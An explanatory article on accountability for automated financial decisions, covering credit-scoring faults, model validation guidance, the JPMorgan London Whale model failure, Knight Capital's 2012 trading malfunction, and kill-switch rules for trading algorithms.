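# Accountability for automated decisions in finance: who approved the model, who validated the data and who could stop it

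## How an automated financial decision is made and what supervisors ask when it fails

Accountability for automated decisions in finance concerns who must answer when software wrongly refuses a loan, places a trade or blocks a payment. An automated decision is one that software makes with little or no human judgement in the individual case. Most rely on a model, a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The practice is much older than the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). The American company Fair, Isaac sold its first credit scoring system in 1958. Financial supervisors, the public bodies that license banks, insurers, lenders and trading firms and monitor their soundness and conduct, hold the firm responsible for whatever its software does. After a failure, they also ask which individuals approved the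 model, who checked its data and tests, and who could have stopped it.

### One loan application

An applicant asks a bank, through its website, for an unsecured loan of £8,000. The numbers are invented, but the steps are the usual ones. The bank's software collects the details she typed in and buys a file on her from a credit bureau, a company that gathers records of people's debts and payments from many lenders. A data owner inside the bank is responsible for the quality of each data feed. The bureau is a vendor, or outside supplier, and any mistakes in its file enter the bank's data. The software then turns the raw records into the variables the model needs, such as the number of payments she missed in the past two years. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a discussion document from the French banking and insurance supervisor, Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) say an evaluation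 should cover this data preparation and any later adjustment of the model's output, because both can change the accuracy and fairness of the result.

Next comes the score. A developer, who may work for the bank or for a vendor, has estimated from past loans how much each variable raises or lowers the risk. In logistic regression, a long-standing method for credit scores, the software multiplies each variable by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant to get a number z, and converts z into a probability of default:

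p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For this applicant, z is −2.75, so p is about 6%. Banks also estimate p with decision trees and neural networks, which they build themselves or buy, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. These methods are harder to interpret than a weighted sum, but their output is still only an estimate.

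The bank needs a cut-off to turn an applicant's probability of default, p, into a decision. Suppose the bank earns £700 if she repays and loses £6,300 if she defaults. Its expected profit is 700(1 − p) − 6,300p, which is positive only when p is below 10%. A credit committee therefore sets the cut-off at 10%, and the software refuses everyone above it. A more cautious committee might choose 8%. The choice depends on how much risk the bank wants to run, so a developer cannot make it on the bank's behalf.

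Before a customer applies for a loan, a validator who took no part in building the bank's lending model has tested it, and a committee has approved it. The model owner, usually a manager in the lending business, is accountable for how the bank uses it. If the bank refuses the loan, software writes and sends the letter, and an operations desk handles exceptions and complaints. In many countries, the law also requires the lender to explain a refusal.

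### Four faults and one letter

At 6% the applicant should get her loan. Any of four faults could lead to a refusal all the same.

| Fault | Estimate | Cut-off | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | 13% | 10% | The bureau put a stranger's missed payment on her file, which added 0.85 to z |
| Bad model | 13% | 10% | The developer had few self-employed borrowers in the sample and gave self-employment too heavy a weight |
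| Wrong cut-off | 6% | 5% | Someone typed 5% in place of 10% during a software change |
| Use outside the approved purpose | 13% | 10% | The committee approved the model for car loans, and the business applied it to unsecured ones |

She would receive much the same letter each time, but the remedies are very different. Correcting the bureau's mix-up helps her and hardly anyone else. A bad weight has affected self-employed applicants since the launch, so the bank has to go back and find them. The mistyped cut-off has affected everyone with an estimate between 5% and 10%, and the bank can list them quickly if it kept the estimates. Nobody has tested what the car-loan model's 13% means for an unsecured loan.

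Saying "the system decided" is accurate in all four cases but doesn't identify who was responsible. Scott Nice, an executive at the technology company Label, says in FinTech Global's *Who is the owner of compliance decisions in automated systems?* that "systems execute configured rules." People approved the logic, set the thresholds and accepted the remaining risk. Nice wants firms to assign separate owners for designing rules, escalating problems and validating models. Most of the people in the article work for companies that sell compliance technology, so their enthusiasm for well-documented automation is unsurprising, but the loan example supports them on this point.

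If a sound model gives each of 100 applicants a 13% chance of default, about 87 of them would repay. A refused applicant who later repays another lender is therefore not proof of a fault, and nor is an accepted applicant who defaults. Because a single outcome is such weak evidence, supervisors look at how the firm built, tested and ran the system.

### Approval, validation and stopping

The question about approval is who accepted which version of the model, for which use, and on what evidence. The version matters because developers retrain models and, as the FSB warns, vendors may change the model underneath a product without adequate notice. The model in use is then no longer the one the committee approved. Asking about the use would immediately expose the problem with the car-loan model. The evidence matters because approving a model after reading its test results and a list of known weaknesses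 is quite different from approving it after a vendor's presentation.

In validation, people able to be objective critically check whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. Supervisors ask who checked the data and the model's performance, and how independent they were. One basic test compares predicted defaults with actual ones. If the model gave each of 1,000 past loans a 6% probability of default, about 60 should have defaulted, and chance alone will seldom push the count outside 45 to 75. A count of 130 means the model is wrong for those borrowers. But the test leaves out the group that matters most to our applicant, the people the bank refused, because they have no repayment record with it. To learn about them, a validator has to look at how they later fared with other lenders, or persuade the bank to accept a small random sample of applicants whose estimated risk is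 above the cut-off.

Validation continues after launch, and Dupont and colleagues distinguish this continuous validation from the initial validation. They drew on workshops with industry volunteers, including a banking group that builds its own credit scores and a consulting firm whose platform combines machine learning with fixed rules. In both cases, machine learning made the initial validation more technical and made previously optional monitoring tools a requirement.

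A department that reports directly to the board is much more independent than a colleague whose bonus depends on the launch date. The FSB says it is essential to keep testing, evaluation, risk management and audit functionally separate from the development team. It also wants the people who do this work to be capable of "effective challenge". This means their criticism must be backed by enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed, so a validator whose objections never lead to action does not qualify.

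Firms easily confuse three questions about stopping an automated system: who could see the fault, who had the right to halt the system, and whether the means of halting it worked. Stop authority is the recognised right of a named person or function to halt or limit an automated system. A kill switch is the technical means of halting the system, or of cancelling its orders at once. In lending, the switch may be just a setting that sends every application to a person for a decision. After the mistyped cut-off, the operations desk would probably notice first, because the acceptance rate would drop overnight. If the desk has no right to suspend automatic refusals, and the manager who has that right sees only a monthly report, the bank goes on refusing people for weeks after its staff first notice the fault.

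A formal right may also go unused. Dupont and colleagues observe that staff can feel more personally exposed when they contradict an algorithm than when they confirm its output. According to the FSB, the weaknesses of oversight in practice include the mistaken belief that human involvement ensures it is effective, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Oversight is harder still when systems act quickly. An AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with limited human direction, can take hundreds of intermediate steps. The FSB considers it impractical for people to monitor such decisions in real time as the use of agents grows.

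### Who holds which duty

Many firms divide these duties among three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk, which in the loan example includes the model owner, the operations desk and usually the developer. The second line is the risk and compliance functions that check the business, normally including the validator. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two did their work. The FSB bases its own advice on this arrangement, but presents it as a set of optional, non-binding practices. A vendor is outside all three lines. It can build the model and supply test results, but someone inside the firm still has to judge them.

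The model inventory is the firm's register of its models, listing each model's owner, uses, approvals and status. It normally also records materiality, which is how much depends on a model's output and therefore how closely the firm should control it. If the inventory lists a model for car loans but the software applies it to unsecured loans, an examiner can see that the model is being used outside its recorded purpose without examining the model itself.

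### How much firms automate

The newest official figures come from a survey that the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets. The results appear in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. The survey found that 86% of firms used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that differences in respondents and scope limit the comparison.

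Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly in modest roles. The same share used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, drawing on the Financial Times, reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself.

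Software decides a lot in finance, even at firms that don't use agents. The loan software described above is not an agent, and a firm using only software like it may refuse thousands of applicants a day. The 2024 survey is a better guide to the extent of automation because it covered individual uses of AI. Financial Institutions News reported that about 55% of these uses involved some automated decision-making; 24% were semi-autonomous, with human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions, and 2% were fully autonomous. This last figure is not comparable with the 2% from 2026, which is a share of firms.

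The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 84% of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework. For individual uses of AI, however, most firms named three or more accountable persons or bodies, which can make it unclear who must answer for a failure. In the 2026 results, 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, according to DIGIT. Vendors supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's own assurances, according to 凤凰网. The firms reported all this about themselves, so the actual position may be worse.

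### What a supervisor can do

Most supervision is routine. American law requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 to 18 months, and the European Central Bank sends inspection teams to the largest banks in the euro area. An examiner reviewing models will typically ask for the inventory, pick a few high-materiality models, read their validation reports and interview the people named in them. The examiner can also test the software. Dupont and colleagues recommend that auditors and supervisors read the code, data and documentation, then test the system as a black box by running it on their own reference dataset and comparing its results with those of a "challenger" model they control. They acknowledge that supervisors need practical expertise in data science to do this.

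Supervisors also have stronger powers than those used in routine supervision. Under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, can demand documents and information. They can commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whose bill the firm pays. They can also restrict a firm's business, fine it and order it to repay customers. American bank regulators can order a bank to stop a practice, impose penalties and require restitution. None of these powers depends on a law about AI. The FCA does not intend to write AI-specific rules, but the law firm Ropes & Gray tells clients not to mistake that for an absence of supervision. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) notes that on 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, *AI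 in financial services* (2026), with governance and accountability as one of three themes. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect supervision and enforcement to follow, over failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 firms.

Whatever power the supervisor uses, it will mostly be reading records, and their dates matter. A validation report written before the launch can't be influenced by knowledge of the failure or the need to explain it, whereas someone writing afterwards knows which weakness proved fatal and may honestly remember having worried about it. Courts reason in the same way. The US Federal Rules of Evidence exempt business records from the ban on hearsay if, among other conditions, someone with knowledge made them at or near the time as a regular practice. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), an English dispute over investment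 losses, the judge, George Leggatt, thought it best in a commercial case to place little if any reliance on witnesses' memories of meetings and conversations, and to rely on the documents and known facts instead.

Rules of evidence do not bind supervisors in their daily work as they bind courts, but the same reasoning applies. A record with an early date can still be false, because a committee can minute an approval without having read the papers and a validator can copy last year's report. Examiners therefore compare such documents with system logs and e-mails, which are seldom written with an examiner in mind.

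## Approving and validating models, 1997 to 2013: the first US guidance and JPMorgan's trading loss

American supervisors' first written guidance on banks' use of models covered consumer lending. On 20 May 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, sent their chief executives a bulletin on credit scoring because its examiners had found some banks misusing the models. Some had applied models to products, applicants or regions the models weren't developed for, without checking that they still worked. Some overrode the scores too often, and some lacked the trained staff or computer systems to track a model's performance. The OCC said these problems threatened banks' soundness as well as fair lending. "Credit scoring models can be used well or badly," said Eugene Ludwig, the head of the agency, according to American Banker's *OCC Bulletin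 Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*.

Under the bulletin, managers had to understand a model thoroughly, use it for its intended purpose and validate it regularly. They also had to review how loans turned out when staff had overruled the score. If the model's performance deteriorated, they had to act, such as by moving the cut-off score or commissioning a new model. The bulletin assigned these duties to "bank management" in general and did not specify who should check whose work.

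A second bulletin, the OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), dealt with that for models of every kind. The OCC said validators should be as independent as possible from the people who build the model. Before a model goes into use, validators should record their tests and why they concluded it was valid. Internal audit should verify that no model goes live without the validators' formal approval. At a small bank that cannot afford independent reviewers, senior managers should approve the important models themselves. The OCC also wanted banks to audit input data separately. It rejected the idea that a vendor's model needs no checking because it has "met the market test". Banks that did check such models often found material errors.

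Two points in the 2000 bulletin are relevant to JPMorgan's trading loss twelve years later. The first is that people can change a model to evade risk limits or disguise losses. A modest change in an assumption about volatility can sharply reduce the risk that a bank reports, and senior managers will rarely notice. The second is that spreadsheet formulas are usually simple enough for a second person to easily build an identical model from scratch. If the results agree exactly, the two versions are very unlikely to contain the same mistake.

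### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, joined the OCC in issuing much broader guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by the Federal Reserve's reference number, SR 11-7. It replaced the OCC's 2000 bulletin and remained in effect until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) superseded it.

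The 2011 guidance defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates. A spreadsheet can be a model, and so can a method whose inputs are entirely expert judgement, as long as its output is a number. A fixed rule that blocks every payment above £10,000 automates a decision, but it would presumably fall outside the definition because it doesn't estimate anything.

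According to the regulators, model risk has two main causes. A model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for something it cannot do. A bank should also look at its models together, because models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

The guidance divides validation into three parts. The first, an evaluation of *conceptual soundness*, examines the model's theory, assumptions and choice of variables, and whether the data represent the customers or markets in question. For the lending model described earlier, a validator would ask how many self-employed borrowers were in the sample, and would also change the inputs slightly, since a large jump in the estimate suggests that the model is unstable.

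*Ongoing monitoring* begins when the model goes into use. Staff check that the inputs are still accurate, that the code is correct, that only approved people can change it and that every change is logged. They compare the model's results with those from other models or data, which the regulators call benchmarking. They also analyse overrides. If staff constantly overrule a model and do better as a result, it probably needs rebuilding. The regulators single out spreadsheets and other tools that users build for themselves as "particularly prone to model risk".

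*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's estimates with what happened. Its best-known form, back-testing, makes this comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The regulators' example is value at risk (VaR), a measure of how much a portfolio might lose. A one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence means that, if the model is right, the loss should exceed $100 million on only about one trading day in 20. A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct model should produce 12 or 13 such losses, and chance alone will seldom take the count outside 6 to 19. If the model reports half the true figure, and daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the bank will see about 51 such losses in a year, so counting them makes the error easy to detect.

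None of this helps unless the people who find a fault can get it corrected. The guidance's central principle is therefore effective challenge, which the FSB still asks for. The American regulators say it depends on incentives, competence and influence. They would judge independence by "actions and outcomes", and treat separate reporting lines only as a support for it. They are sceptical about relying on a model's users to challenge it, because users are less likely to object to a result that benefits them.

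The board is ultimately responsible for model risk and decides how much to tolerate, but it normally delegates the work to senior managers. Risk-control staff manage the independent review and need the authority to restrict a model's use. If validation reveals significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are resolved. Control staff may grant temporary exceptions, but these need limits, such as a deadline for finishing the validation. Internal audit has to judge, among other things, whether the validators have the skill and standing to object.

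Much of the guidance concerns record-keeping. A bank's model inventory should include models in development and those recently retired, as well as those in use. Each entry should list the model's inputs, any restrictions on its use, who developed and validated it, the dates of completed and planned checks, and how long it is expected to remain valid. Documentation should enable someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its limits are. The regulators acknowledge that developers who know a model well may not see the point of documenting it, and they advise banks to give them incentives to do so.

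### A new value-at-risk model at JPMorgan

Nine months after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase approved a new VaR model for its Chief Investment Office (CIO), the unit that invested deposits the bank had not lent out. The CIO's traders in London held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the likelihood that companies will default. In the first quarter of 2012 they roughly tripled the portfolio's net face value, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The positions were so large that other traders called Bruno Iksil, who placed the trades, the "London Whale". The portfolio eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

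A task force of the bank's own managers and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations each conducted a long investigation that reconstructed the approval, publishing their reports in January and March 2013 respectively. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, doubted the task force's independence, noting that its view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was by its own description consistent with Dimon's. That is a good reason to be wary of what the task force wrote about the bank's top management. Its findings on the model are easier to trust, because they embarrass the bank and because the Senate investigators, who had their own access to the bank's e-mails, reached much the same conclusions.

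According to the task force, one of the traders responsible for the portfolio thought that the existing model overstated the portfolio's risk. He told a quantitative analyst who reported to him to develop a new one. The analyst had never built a VaR model, and the bank did not give him enough of the support he asked for. He was also building a model that would measure the risk of his own boss's trading. The trader may well have been sincere, and a model that overstates risk does need correcting, but he also stood to gain from a lower risk figure.

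By January 2012 the CIO urgently needed the lower VaR figure. It was over its VaR limit and had helped to push the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved an increase in the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, by which time the CIO expected to have its new model. On 23 January the trader e-mailed the analyst to "keep the pressure" on the reviewers, according to the task force's report, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result, and thought that they may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws.

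These reviewers belonged to the Model Review Group, a team outside the CIO. They concentrated on the method and on test results that the CIO had supplied. They required only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results closely. They also did not compare the new model's figures with the old model's, because they assumed the new model would be more accurate since it was more sophisticated, even though they were supposed to establish whether it was more accurate. The 2011 guidance had recommended running an original model and its adjusted version in parallel and testing both against actual results. Had the reviewers done this, they would at least have had to explain why the reported risk was about to fall by half.

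The Model Review Group noticed that staff had to copy and paste data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. It nevertheless approved the model at the end of January, on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process and correct another significant flaw. According to the task force, the group had no basis for believing that the CIO could automate the calculation in the time allowed. The CIO never automated it, and neither the group nor the CIO's risk managers checked.

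The new model immediately lowered the risk that JPMorgan reported to investors. On 13 April the bank published an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model and revised that figure to $129 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR*.

### An error of a factor of two

When the Model Review Group looked again after the losses, it found several mistakes in the spreadsheets. The most striking was in a formula that measured how much a rate had moved. The analyst had meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

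intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

used: (new − old) / (new + old)

Suppose a rate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%. The intended formula divides the change by the average of the two rates, 0.10 / 1.05, which gives a movement of about 9.5%. The formula in the spreadsheet divides it by their sum, 0.10 / 2.10, which gives about 4.8%. The sum of two rates is always twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every movement calculated with this formula, and therefore halved the measured volatility. In a simple VaR model with normally distributed returns, the 95% figure is 1.645 times the daily volatility times the value of the position, so halving the volatility halves the VaR.

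The task force thought that the error had probably halved volatility and lowered the VaR, but could not establish by how much, partly because the error may not have affected every instrument. The new method would have changed the figure even without the error, so the error alone may not explain why the CIO's reported risk fell by half. Such mistakes are familiar. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes how people mistype data and formulas, and how colleagues introduce more errors as a file circulates. If a second analyst had rebuilt the calculation independently, as the OCC had suggested for spreadsheets in 2000, the two sets of results would have differed on the first run.

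### Who could have withdrawn the model

The Model Review Group had the clearest opportunity to intervene. It had approved the model subject to conditions, so it had good reason to ask in February whether the CIO had met them and, if not, to seek a return to the old model. But the approval did not lapse when the work was left undone, and the CIO had little reason to hurry because it already had the lower risk figure.

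The CIO's own risk managers saw the figures daily and could have objected. The task force concluded that they were too passive and saw themselves more as consumers of the model than as responsible for it. They let the analyst who had built the model run it, and he still reported to the trading side. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the task force found that these risk managers were not independent enough and that the unit's new chief risk officer was still learning the role. He had started just as the portfolio was becoming more dangerous.

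More senior people had warnings too. The Senate subcommittee found that the CIO breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In early March another of the bank's measures, which estimates losses over a year in very bad conditions, put the portfolio's potential loss at $6.3 billion. The CIO's chief market risk officer dismissed the results as "garbage". He may have had technical reasons to doubt them, and the match with the final loss is partly luck. But the 2011 guidance asked banks to investigate when a benchmark differed this much from the main model. JPMorgan's own *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), published during its inquiry, called the unit's judgement, execution and escalation of problems in the first quarter "poor". The task force also found that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told", as quoted by CFO.

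The OCC could also have intervened. According to the subcommittee, the bank should have obtained the agency's approval before using the model for this portfolio, but did not. The bank had, however, told the OCC in routine reports in January that the CIO was over its limit and that a new model would soon reduce its VaR substantially. The examiners did not follow up, although the OCC had warned nearly twelve years earlier that changing a model can be a way around a limit.

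Several people could have forced the bank to reconsider, but each could assume that someone else was checking. British rules that took effect in 2016 are meant to prevent this by making named managers personally accountable.

### How much blame validation deserves

JPMorgan had a specialist review group, a written approval and a list of required improvements. If an examiner had asked in February 2012 only whether the new model had been validated, the bank would have said yes and had documents to prove it, but those documents were weak evidence that the model worked.

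Validators can reasonably argue that missing an error is not always negligence. The opening address at a 2006 OCC workshop described models as imperfect from the outset, and validation as a costly process that yields the best available evidence that a model is good. The closing slides, *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, add that validation is not a "pass-fail" test. The Federal Reserve and OCC accept that model risk remains even after skilled modelling and robust validation, which is why they also recommend limits on use and continued monitoring. A competent reviewer can miss a misplaced divisor in one of many linked spreadsheets. If every undetected error counted as negligence, sensible people would not agree to validate models.

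Changing the model was not improper in itself, either. When analysts asked why the bank had changed it, Dimon replied that models are constantly changed and updated. MSCI, a company that supplies risk models to investors, thought any other answer would have been more worrying, since models must change as markets and trading do. It was more troubled by how the new model worked as a control, because the CIO managed to increase its risk in a way the model did not capture.

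This defence applies to errors that nobody had found, but not to the manual process, which the reviewers had identified as prone to error before they approved the model. They could have prevented the damage without discovering the faulty formula, either by keeping the old model in force until the CIO had automated the new one or by setting a fixed date for the approval to expire. Either course would have made automation a condition of approval rather than a recommendation. The main drawback for the bank would have been an uncomfortable VaR figure for a few more weeks.

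The case also shows that separate reporting lines can do little to make a review independent. The Model Review Group did not report to the traders, but it relied on their tests, worked to their timetable and never made them finish the work. Under the 2011 guidance, independence should be judged by actions and outcomes, and by that standard the group was much less independent than its reporting line suggested. Even back-testing would have been a weaker check than it appears, because it depends on honest profit and loss figures, and the traders had been valuing their positions too favourably. In July 2012 the bank reduced its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million after losing confidence in their valuations.

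It is harder to say how much of the $6.2 billion a correct model would have saved. The Senate subcommittee argued that the new model ended the CIO's breach of its VaR limit and let the CIO take on much more risk. Under the old model, the traders would have had to cut their positions or keep asking for a higher limit, which would have drawn attention to them. But the bank had just responded to one CIO breach by raising the limit, and it tolerated hundreds of others. A correct VaR might have produced one more warning for managers who were already ignoring many. The model made the position easier to build, but the traders chose the trades and the managers let them continue.

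Regulators punished JPMorgan for its control failures as well as the trading. In January 2013 the OCC ordered the bank to correct deficiencies, including in how it managed model risk. That September the bank agreed to pay about $920 million in penalties to American and British authorities.

The CIO's senior managers had the power to stop Iksil's trading, and they eventually used it in March 2012, about seven weeks before the bank abandoned the model. The order prevented new trades, but the existing positions were too large to sell quickly without moving the market further against the bank. JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion in May, and the loss later grew by more than $4 billion.

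## Stopping a trading algorithm, 2010 to 2026: Knight Capital, Citigroup and the kill switch rules

JPMorgan's managers had weeks to stop the trading in London, but a firm may have only minutes when software places the orders. With this danger in mind, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that connect directly to an exchange and covers trading with their own money as well as their customers' orders.

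### Checks before an order leaves

Under the rule, a broker's systems must check each order before it reaches the exchange. They must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders. These checks have to happen before the trade because a trade is hard to undo. Once the exchange has matched an order to buy, the broker owns the shares, even if the purchase put it over its limit.

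The broker must keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, so customers cannot set or loosen the limits on their own trading. The rule ended naked access, in which some brokers let fast-trading customers send an exchange orders that carried the broker's name but bypassed its systems. A narrow exception lets a broker leave certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker.

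A broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker based in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 began with software it had stopped using nine years earlier. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

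Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from the firm's other systems and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it would stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg, which then had no way to stop sending child orders.

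In 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to open on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work. The flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

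From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth received 212 parent orders and kept sending child orders for them long after they were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router.

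In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

### No procedure for halting

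As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades the systems could not match to an order. The account received trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these ones had come from. It had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked the limit to the software that sent orders. The firm's main monitoring tool did not display limits or generate automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

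Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading. The team made matters worse when it tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders with the flag now started it there too. Reinstating an earlier version is a sensible response to many software failures, and it would have done little harm here if someone had disconnected the router first.

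Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, an error that cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

In March 2012 the chief executive had signed the annual certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed, but still treated it as a violation. Better wording would not have prevented the failure, because the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements all believed that Knight complied. They relied on an assessment that had mainly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked.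 Such an assessment cannot reveal a missing control, and this one did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### The arithmetic of stopping

A faulty trading system goes on losing money until someone detects the fault, decides to stop the system and carries out the decision. If it loses money at a steady rate, then:

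loss = loss rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Knight lost $460 million over about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. This is only an average, and it assigns Knight's entire eventual loss on the positions to those 45 minutes, but it gives an idea of what delay cost. At that rate, stopping after ten minutes would have limited the loss to about $100 million, and each extra minute cost nearly as much as the SEC's penalty.

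The SEC does not say how the 45 minutes were divided among the three times. Since senior staff saw the position at the opening, detection probably took little of it, and they must have spent most of it working out what was wrong and what to do. A kill switch would not have helped much while everyone was still looking for the cause. Knight needed someone with the authority to disconnect the router before the cause was known.

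| Control | Effect on the loss | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent to someone who has to respond | Shortens the time to detect | Staff did not treat the 97 e-mails as alerts |
| A written threshold for halting and a named person with stop authority | Shortens the time to decide | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect |
| A tested kill switch | Shortens the time to act | Staff had no set procedure for halting the router |
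| An automatic limit that blocks orders | Cuts all three times to almost nothing | The limits were not linked to the sending of orders |

The automatic limit would have made by far the largest difference. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales, at an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate the account would have reached its $2 million limit within the first second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, so it would have lost about $140,000 on $2 million of them. Because the account also held trades from other sources, a limit that low might have halted the router on ordinary days. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the trading within a minute, with a loss of about $7 million. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note by the law firm WilmerHale, lists among its lessons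 that a system needs controls that halt it when it behaves abnormally.

The formula assumes a steady rate of loss, but an attempted repair can change that rate. Suppose one faulty server loses $2 million a minute for 30 minutes, and a mistaken repair then spreads the fault to all eight servers for another 15. The firm loses $60 million in the first period and, at $16 million a minute, $240 million in the second. These figures are invented, because the SEC does not say when Knight removed the new code, but they show why it is risky to attempt repairs on a system still connected to the market.

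### The European rules

The European Union brought most of these controls together in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which has applied to investment firms since January 2018. Firms and supervisors call it RTS 6 because it was one of a series of regulatory technical standards. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

A person designated by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm before the firm starts using it or substantially updates it. The firm must test the algorithm away from its live systems and set limits on the number of financial instruments it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of trading venues. The firm must also record the date and nature of every material change to the software, who made it and who approved it. A supervisor could use these records to find out quickly who had approved a faulty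 version. They might not have revealed Knight's mistake, though, because a record of what a technician meant to install does not prove that the code is on all eight servers.

While the algorithm is running, the firm's systems must automatically block orders whose price, value or volume is outside set limits, and must cap the number of messages sent to a venue. They must also disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. This last control is well suited to a failure like Power Peg. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor the algorithm in real time, with alerts arriving within five seconds of the event, a period in which Knight lost about $850,000 on average.

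RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all venues. The firm must therefore know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to contact someone who does, and the firm needs a policy on when to use it. The regulation leaves the firm to decide who should order its use and how large a loss would justify it.

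After a firm cancels its orders, it still holds the positions from completed trades, and the algorithm may send new orders. RTS 6 therefore separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and for managing the remaining orders and positions.

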